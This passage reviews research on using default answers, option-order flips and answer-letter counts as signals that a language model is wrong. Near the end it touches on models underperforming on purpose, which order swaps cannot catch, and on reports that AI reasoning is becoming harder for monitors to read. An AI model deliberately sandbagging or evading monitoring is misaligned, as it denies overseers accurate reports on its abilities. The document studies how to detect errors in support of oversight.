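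### A default or an ordinary wrong answer?

The wording of the extra option made little difference. Models chose "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" about as often as "Unknown". They also chose the irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" about as often, with the rate changing by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. The habit therefore depends on the option's role in the question rather than on its label or position.

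Ling and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a third option triggers the habit, but the models did respond to the content of the questions. FLD and FOLIO also contain questions whose facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so "Unknown" is correct. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on those questions, compared with 34.5% on questions with a true or false answer.

Another possible explanation is that many of the "Unknown" answers in these two tests were mistakes about the content and only partly defaults. "Unknown" here means that the facts don't settle the matter, and a model that fails to find a long proof has some reason to conclude that they don't. The models attributed 94.6% to 100% of their "Unknown" answers to the question rather than to their own inability. An exam question with one right answer among four options gives a model no such reason, which would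 explain why "Unknown" was so rare there.

On FLD, the rate of "Unknown" rose with the number of steps in the shortest proof, as the hypothesis predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.32. But it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. Training also affected the rate. Among four sizes of Google's Gemma model, instruction fine-tuning made "Unknown" more common in the two smallest and had little effect in the two largest. This fits the fallback answer that Kang and colleagues trained their models to give.

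### Questions with nothing to get wrong

Some questions have no right answer. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) showed 14 models pairs of short stories and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. The researchers told the models that both events had lasted equally long, so the question was only about how long each one felt.

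In one version of the test, the models could also answer "same" or "cannot tell". OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models answered "same" up to 85% of the time in some conditions. Qwen models avoided choosing a story about 10% of the time, mostly by answering "cannot tell", and Gemma models almost always chose one.

The frequent "same" answers don't show that gpt-oss was unable to tell the stories apart. When it had to pick one, the smaller gpt-oss model usually picked the story that research on time perception predicts would feel longer to the character. It did so 77% of the time when that story came first and 71% when it came second, compared with 96% and 46% for Gemma 3 27B. An overseer would therefore suspect gpt-oss after counting noncommittal answers, but Gemma after checking for order effects. "Same" may also be a literal answer to a question that has just stated that the events were equally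 long.

Questions of taste also produce false alarms. A model that picks the first of two equally pleasant shades of white isn't missing any knowledge. An overseer who mixes such questions with factual ones, or includes subjective comparisons like those of Labruna and colleagues, will collect defaults that are unrelated to gaps in what the model knows.

Even the choice of questions can produce a false alarm. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four models score each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, so the order of the options could not affect the scores. But 37 of the 1,140 questions had a right answer at D that referred to the other options, such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing them. GPT-4.1 mini was right only 77.4% of the time when the correct option was listed as D, which could be mistaken for a bias against D. When Hanna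 and Feng removed the questions whose right answer referred to other options, this figure rose to 82.6%.

Small models told to do badly can also concentrate their answers on one position, even though they can answer many of the items correctly. Cacioli found this in one of three models.

### Hard problems that scatter the answers

In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) had four small models solve each problem in a large mathematics collection 40 times, writing out their reasoning. The collection sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The harder the level, the more different answers a model gave to the same problem, and wrong answers were more varied than right ones. If the models had fallen back on fixed answers when they could not solve a problem, their answers to the hardest problems should have been the most uniform.

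Yeom and colleagues measure variety in much the same way as response-position entropy, but they use repeated answers to one problem and don't rescale the result. Their measure is 0 if all 40 answers agree and about 5.3 if all 40 differ. A model that answered "0" to every problem it couldn't solve would score low on this measure for those problems.

The answers probably vary partly because a long solution can go wrong at many points, each leading to a different number. The finding doesn't rule out defaults, since a model might answer "0" to a few percent of all hard problems, and counting the answers to each problem separately wouldn't reveal this. But an overseer waiting for answers to become uniform would miss most of the model's failures on hard problems. In mathematics, disagreement between repeated answers is a better sign of difficulty than uniformity.

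The form of the answer matters here as much as the subject. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, which are now old. Graduate students had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options, the largest model gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, and that answer was right on 48% of the questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, the same model gave its most common answer only 46% of the time, and that answer was right on 17%.

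A multiple-choice test can hide instability too. Hanna and Feng found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its chosen option on 55% of MMLU questions when they rotated the options. When asked to reason first, the model still changed its choice on 53%, but the standard deviation of its recall across the four letters fell from 5.6 to 0.8, so its accuracy was almost the same wherever the right answer appeared. An overseer who checked only for a favored letter would see nothing wrong, as with a model whose balanced training labels had left it with no favored answer.

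### False beliefs that survive every reordering

The most serious misses are stable false beliefs, such as the belief that Mercury is the hottest planet. The model picks the wrong option because of its content, whatever order the options are in.

Such errors are common. Llama 3 8B made many on the biopsychology exam that Zotos and colleagues used. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports more from a model that returns probabilities for the options without writing text. On a cybersecurity test, 62.6% of that model's answers stayed the same in all four rotations. Of these stable answers, 21.3% were wrong, compared with 62.5% of the unstable ones. Stable answers therefore accounted for about 36% of the model's errors.

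Methods that reduce order flips can turn unstable errors into stable ones, so an overseer loses some of the warnings that flips provide. Ok and colleagues tested a method that shows the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option, and picks the option with the largest product. It removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which the model settled on the same wrong option rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of the new cases, that option had already been the model's most frequent choice.

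Different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and that more accurate models agree more.

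Students, too, sometimes choose the same wrong answer because of its content. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examined a physics test on which seven questions had very low scores. In two groups of students, 89% and 88% of the wrong answers to those questions matched a known misconception about motion. Someone who saw only the answer letters might mistake this agreement for a default.

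Repetition alone doesn't separate false beliefs from defaults. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding then shuffled the options of 48 questions twice. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option in all three orders on only 56% of them, so some of its apparent certainty came partly from the options' positions. It also chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. Some of the stable errors may not be errors. On six of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all disagreed with the answer key, and Ding suspects that a few of the keys are wrong.

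Simhi and colleagues examined models' errors on questions that the models could answer correctly in another setting. They found that 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports the same kind of error in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, and rules out noise as the explanation. An overseer may therefore see neither a default answer nor any hesitation when a model gets such a question wrong.

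### Round numbers, stock phrases and refusals

Free-text answers have no positions or option letters, so a default is a phrase, number or refusal that a model gives to many different questions. A false belief instead leads the model to give the same answer when asked one question many times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

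Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that treats varied answers as suspicious. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are partly a matter of definition, since the researchers had selected those errors for their lack of variety, but the detector still cannot catch an error that a model always repeats.

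There is less evidence of free-text answers that recur across different questions. Round numbers are the clearest case. When Hanna and Feng asked for scores from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave almost only multiples of 5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much finer scores. Rounding often left two options with the same score. On MMLU, whether Llama's answer was correct depended on the tie-breaking rule for 21.2% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for Claude. On an easier science test, the figures were 15.4% and 2.8%.

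Models might produce more ties on MMLU because they round more on harder questions, as Gideon and colleagues found people do. But a model that always rounded to the nearest 5 would also produce more ties on a hard test, because more of the options would have similar scores before rounding. A rounded score is also only partly a default, since the model still gives a good option 90 and a poor one 20.

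Stated confidence may be a better candidate for a miss. Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini stated about 92% confidence on AIME problems, with little variation, even though it got most of them wrong. But only three of the 50 problems yielded a usable confidence figure, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

A model can use stock phrases often without those phrases being any guide to its competence. Bao and Srikumar found that Qwen3-32B appealed to psychological research or a named theory, such as "cognitive load theory", in 38.6% of the reasoning passages they examined, without being asked to. Its choice of story matched the research prediction 80.7% of the time when it used such language and 81.7% when it didn't.

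Refusals are not always a reliable sign that a model lacks knowledge. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, "I don't know" was a useful warning from one model and a poor one from the other. A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as safety training that leads it to decline a question about poisons.

### The four combinations

The table gives a documented case of each combination of default and competence. "Competent" here means the model did better than guessing on the relevant questions when it had to choose one of the original options. Three of the cases come from Ling and colleagues, and the false belief comes from the biopsychology exam.

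| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | *False alarm.* DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of FLD. Without that option, it answered those questions better than chance. | *Correct warning.* GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of FLD. Without that option, it got 52.5% of those questions right, about what guessing would earn. |
| **No default** | *Correct silence.* DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" on 0.2% of a grade-school science test and got 98.8% right. | *Miss.* Llama 3 8B chose the same wrong option in all six orders on 32% of the biopsychology questions it missed. |

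## How well would default answers work as a warning signal?

An overseer can judge a warning signal by its sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers it flags. Researchers usually test signals against an answer key, because finding a model's competence limit takes many repetitions. An answer key makes a signal look worse when a model guesses, since a flag on a lucky guess counts as a false alarm even though the model had no good basis for its answer.

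An overseer who withholds flagged answers, or passes them to a person, is using selective prediction. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the result by its coverage (the share of questions the system still answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). If the signal is a score, a stricter threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk, and plotting the two at different thresholds gives a risk–coverage curve. An order flip either happens or doesn't, so a check with two orders gives only one point on the curve.

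### Asking again with "I don't know"

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, tested a check that needs only two queries per question. They asked each question with its four options, then asked it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random place in the list. They counted any change of answer, whether to "I don't know" or to another option, as an abstention. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which answered immediately, on 100 questions from each of four tests, ranging from common sense to graduate-level science.

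The study compared this with three other methods. In the first, the model was asked only once and was offered "I don't know" from the start. In the second, self-evaluation, the model checked its own answer. The third withheld an answer when the output entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over tokens, was more than one standard deviation above average. The study's main measure, composite risk, is the sum of the wrong answers a method returns and the right answers it withholds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results.

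| Method | Queries | Wrong answers returned (share of all questions) | Published composite risk | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 40.3% | 40.3% | – | – |
| Offer "I don't know" once | 1 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 3% | 1% |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 19% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold | 1 | 32.0% | 36.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Second Guess | 2 | 20.1% | 29.4% | 50% | 16% |

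Second Guess halved the share of wrong answers, so it flagged about half of them (322 of 644). Its composite risk is 9.3 points higher than its share of wrong answers, which means it also flagged right answers on 9.3% of all questions. That is 149 of the 956 right answers, or 16%. Overall, 68% of its flags were on wrong answers.

The published composite risk for self-evaluation is too low because it counts no right answers as withheld. The detailed results imply that the method returned 864 right answers, 92 fewer than when the models were asked once. Counting those 92 would raise the risk to about 38%. The comparison with entropy may unfairly favor Second Guess, which withheld 29% of all answers, while the entropy threshold withheld only 13%. A lower threshold would have caught more errors with a single query, and the study doesn't compare the two methods at equal coverage.

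### The effect of the base rate

The 68% figure depends on how often the models were wrong, and they were wrong unusually often. The next table applies the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate to 1,000 answers at other error rates.

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 94 | 68% | 28% |
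| 20% | 100 | 125 | 44% | 13% |
| 5% | 25 | 148 | 14% | 3% |
| 1% | 5 | 154 | 3% | 0.6% |

At an error rate of 5%, withholding every flagged answer would stop 25 wrong answers and hold back 148 right ones. This would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least six times as much harm as withholding a right one. A wrong answer might do that much harm in a medical setting, but a person would still have to review 173 answers to find the 25 wrong ones.

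The shares of wrong and right answers flagged would probably change with the model's error rate. On CommonsenseQA, the easiest of the four tests, Second Guess flagged 37% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. At those rates, if the model erred 5% of the time, about 20% of flags would be on wrong answers. On SuperGPQA, the graduate-level test, it flagged 59% of wrong answers but also 41% of right ones, so a flag was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

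Lucky guesses may explain much of this. With four options, random guessing produces about one right answer for every three wrong ones. If all 249 wrong answers on SuperGPQA were guesses, about 83 of the 151 right answers were lucky guesses, and flags on those were justified. Some of the wrong answers probably reflected false beliefs rather than guesses, which would lower the number of lucky guesses.

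The benefit also shrank as models became more accurate. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to their results, and on that line composite risk stops improving at an accuracy of about 83%. Qwen3-4B, which scored 86% on CommonsenseQA, gained nothing. Leading models score above 83% on many exams, so they would benefit only on harder material.

### A changed answer is not always a default

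Second Guess detects unstable answers rather than a preferred position. Of the 471 flags, 439 came from a switch to another of the original options. The models chose "I don't know" on only 32 of the 1,600 questions, which fits the finding that models rarely chose "Unknown" when it was added to four-option exams.

The method would even miss many pure defaults. If a model always answers "B" and the original options keep their order, putting "I don't know" in third, fourth or fifth place leaves the same text beside B, so the answer doesn't change. The method would flag this model on only 40% of questions, and a model that always answers "A" on only 20%, but it would flag a random guesser at least 75% of the time.

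Moving every option one place along catches all such defaults, because it puts a different text beside every letter. Reversing the list also works if the number of options is even, but with five options the third stays in place, so a model that always chooses it would look consistent. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* compares how much computation such checks take.

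The 2025 paper lists three choices for ordering the options. For a question with ten options, trying every possible order takes about 3.6 million queries, trying every rotation takes ten, and trying the original order and its reverse takes two.

If a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, that doesn't prove it prefers a position. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and shuffled only those that the model had practically ruled out when it judged each option separately. The leading candidates kept their places and letters, yet Qwen3-8B changed 15.3% of its answers, compared with 17.8% when the researchers shuffled all the options.

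### How well order flips detect errors

*Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) measured order flips in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores the options directly instead of writing text. Laya answered 951 questions, each with its options in about four different orders, and its answer changed on 245 of them. Averaged over the orders, its accuracy was 41.6% on those questions and 78.6% on the others. Those 245 questions therefore accounted for about 49% of its errors and 16% of its right answers, nearly the same rates as for Second Guess. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models and tests were very different, and a language model wrote Laya's answer key.

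The rates can also differ greatly between models. On the biopsychology exam that Zotos and colleagues used, about 45% of Llama 3 70B's flips were on questions it got wrong, compared with 28% for Yi 34B, which flipped far more often. An overseer would have to measure the rates for each model before relying on its flips.

Checking only two option orders takes fewer queries but misses some unstable answers. Among the questions on which Laya's answer changed at all, comparing two random orders revealed the change in 77% of those with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve.

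A confidence-weighted vote over all the orders did little to correct Laya's mistakes, raising accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7%. Answers flipped on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% of those in the most confident third. An overseer who can see a model's confidence therefore already has much of the information that flips provide. Khan and L suggest asking again in another order only when confidence is low, which saves queries but misses the flips among confident answers.

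### Probability, entropy and repeated sampling

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation where developers reveal them, because the model computes them anyway. Repeated sampling requires more computation but works without them. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an older comparison, measured how often different methods led to the right decision about whether to answer or abstain. For ChatGPT on MMLU, agreement among repeated answers was right 74% of the time, token probability 72%, an added "none of the above" option 69%, and asking the model to reflect on its answer 63%.

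Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Given one right and one wrong answer to trivia questions, it ranked the wrong one as riskier 88% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B but only 75% for Gemma 3 4B. It failed mainly on wrong answers that a model repeated confidently. Qwen3 4B gave many of these, and semantic entropy scored them the same as right answers that never varied.

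Such errors limit how much selective prediction can reduce risk. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues could bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% with entropy alone only if the system answered very few questions. They did better by adding a classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The classifier requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

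Order flips have the same weakness, because a stable false belief produces no flip. Other signals may also miss these errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) examined questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order. Average confidence on those questions was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source of confidence scores the researchers tried, including a classifier trained on internal activations. Combining flips with confidence scores would therefore leave many of these errors undetected.

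None of these studies compares order flips with repeated sampling at an equal number of queries. An evaluator can combine the two by shuffling the options before each sample, which adds no queries. Disagreement would then reveal both answers that change when the same prompt is repeated and answers that depend on the position of the options.

### When a model reasons first

When a model reasons before answering, some of the signals that take little compute become much less useful. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. The table gives its results for Qwen3-VL-8B on mathematics problems. A score of 1 means a signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0 means it does no better than a random ranking.

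| Signal | Answering at once | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Average token entropy | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

By the time a model states its answer, its reasoning has usually already implied it, so the answer is easy to predict from the preceding text whether or not it is right. To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. On a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures, the score for probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

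Agreement was the most reliable signal when the model reasoned, though not on every task. When the model had to identify pet breeds, prompting it to reason lowered the score for agreement from 0.53 to 0.26. Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write a passage of reasoning for each one.

An order flip is also a disagreement between answers, so it may remain useful in reasoning models when token probabilities don't. This is a guess, because Welch and colleagues didn't reorder any options. Testing two orders would take a fifth as many runs as drawing ten samples, but it would give less information about how unstable an answer is.

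### Setting a threshold

An overseer still has to decide which answers to accept. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a method that works with any uncertainty score. It tries the score on questions with known answers and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. With a single threshold fixed in advance and 95% confidence, the simpler of their two formulas is

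upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted answers. Suppose that 1,000 answers to the test questions show no flip and 30 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, and the upper limit is 6.9%. Their more exact formula gives about 4%, so an overseer who wanted an error rate below 5% could accept unflipped answers on that basis.

The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those used to set the threshold, so an overseer has to look for out-of-distribution input in another way.

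### Order swaps when a model is the judge

Order swaps are easiest to use when a model judges which of two texts is better, because there are only two orders to try. If the verdict changes, an evaluator can count the pair as a tie, drop it, or pass it to a person. Suppose a judge prefers system X in both orders on 50 pairs, prefers system Y in both orders on 20, and changes its verdict on 30. Counting those 30 as ties gives X a score of 65%. Dropping them gives X 50 of the remaining 70 pairs, or 71%. If a person reviews them, X's score could end up anywhere from 50% to 80%.

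The ties are ambiguous, since a flip may mean that the texts are equally good or that the judge couldn't tell which was better. A person may be able to distinguish the two cases, but the pairs that cause flips are often hard for people too.

In Ebadian and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 47% of the pairs of research designs when their order was swapped. It would have been wrong about 34% of the time if shown each pair once, in a random order. If people reviewed every pair on which the verdict changed, about 19% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, but people would have to review nearly half the pairs. Opus 5 changed its verdict on only about one pair in six, and about 6% of its remaining verdicts would be wrong. A stronger judge therefore leaves people less to review, though swapping the order still misses verdicts that are wrong in both orders.

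### A small trial

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) used reordering in a system that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them with Claude Sonnet 5. The system scored 84% on a test of 50 four-option questions, which did not look unusual. But it chose A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times.

To reduce the apparent bias toward D, Chauhan asked each question with the options in two more orders and took a majority vote, keeping the original answer if all three differed. This changed four answers and raised the score to 92%. On a separate set of 41 development questions, it changed two answers and raised the score from 85.4% to 90.2%. All six changes were corrections, but Chauhan notes that six is too few to establish why the method worked.

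The high count for D was only partly due to bias. After the vote, the system still chose D 20 times but made only four mistakes in total, so D must have been the right answer to at least 16 of the 50 questions. If the right answers had been spread evenly across the letters, D would have been right on 12 or 13. An overseer who saw only the letter counts would have overestimated the bias.

### Watching a batch for unfamiliar input

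An overseer could also count how often each answer letter appears in a large batch of answers. Some networks fall back on a constant output when their input is unfamiliar, so a change in these frequencies might mean that the model has begun to receive out-of-distribution input. This method needs no extra queries, but it can't identify which answers are defaults.

The number of answers required depends on how many collapse onto one letter. Suppose that a model normally gives each of ten letters 10% of the time, and that 5% of its answers then become B whatever the question. The share of Bs rises from p₀ = 0.10 to p₁ = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the required number is

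n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

which is roughly 390. The next table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Share of answers that collapse onto one known letter | Ten options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 70 |
| 10% | 105 | 275 |
| 5% | 390 | 1,075 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 6,600 |

These figures assume that the overseer knows which letter to watch. Watching all ten requires a stricter test for each, because there are more chances of a false alarm, and this raises the number of answers needed from 390 to about 640. Response-position entropy is a poor substitute for counting letters here, because the collapse would lower it only from 1 to 0.996, about as much as random variation in 390 answers does.

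A collapse of 5% may also be optimistic. On Cacioli's ten-option exam, defaults to a single letter could explain at most about one in fourteen of Llama-3-8B's guesses, assuming its other answers were evenly spread. If a fifth of a model's input became so unfamiliar that it had to guess, and it defaulted at that rate, only 1.4% of its answers would collapse to the default. Detecting this would take about 4,400 answers.

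The base rate matters for batches too. If one batch in 100 contains such a change, a test at the 5% level that detects 80% of the changes would raise about six false alarms for every true one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one batch in 1,000 would make about 89% of the alarms true, but each batch would need about 810 answers instead of 390.

A real change in which letters the model chooses can have causes other than unfamiliar input. The right answers may have moved to different letters, as in Chauhan's test, or the developer may have updated the model. Someone may have changed the prompt or added solved examples to it. The new questions may be familiar but harder. Their options may also differ in quality, which reversed the position bias of some models Yin and colleagues tested. A model told to underperform can also concentrate its answers on certain letters.

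Randomly shuffling the options before each question removes one of these explanations, because the right answers are then spread evenly across the letters on average. An overseer can investigate the others by asking the questions in a suspicious batch again with the options reordered and comparing the flip rate with an earlier batch's. Neither check would detect unfamiliar input that causes confident errors or guesses spread evenly over the letters.

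### When only the answers are visible

Order swaps and letter counts are black-box signals, meaning they require only a model's answers. They are most useful to outside evaluators who can't see token probabilities or internal activations, and to overseers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning.

Written reasoning is becoming less dependable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), developers typically use one model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, but several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

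GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Swapping the order of the options still works when a model writes no reasoning, but many tasks that AI agents perform have no list of options.

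Swapping the order of the options also does little to catch a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose, since the model could choose the same wrong option in both orders.

### What training against position bias removes

Developers have good reasons to reduce position bias, but this also removes some of the warnings. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on new questions, shuffling the options during training. They also trained a version whose layout hides the order of the options from the model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

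| Version | Questions with a flip | Average error rate | Share of errors on questions with a flip | Share of right answers on questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 30.9% | 49% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 7.2% | 13.7% | 29% | 4% |
| Order hidden from the model | 0.5% | 14.0% | under 4% | under 1% |

Fine-tuning with shuffled options more than halved the error rate, so an overseer would be better off with the new model even though the warning signal catches a smaller share of its errors. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the new training questions, since a version trained on them without shuffling was equally accurate. That version flipped on 11.4% of questions, so shuffling removed some of the flips without reducing errors.

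Hiding the order nearly eliminated the signal. That model was still wrong 14% of the time, but almost none of its errors came with a flip. An overseer who still treated a stable answer as a sign of competence would miss almost all of these errors.

Training with shuffled options didn't fully remove the position bias, though ordinary questions seldom revealed what remained. When Khan and L gave the models 12 options with identical descriptions, the original model favored its most likely position over its least likely by a factor of 4.9. The factor was still 2.2 after training with shuffled options, compared with 1.2 for the model that couldn't see the order. A model that rarely flips on familiar questions can therefore still favor a position when nothing else distinguishes the options.
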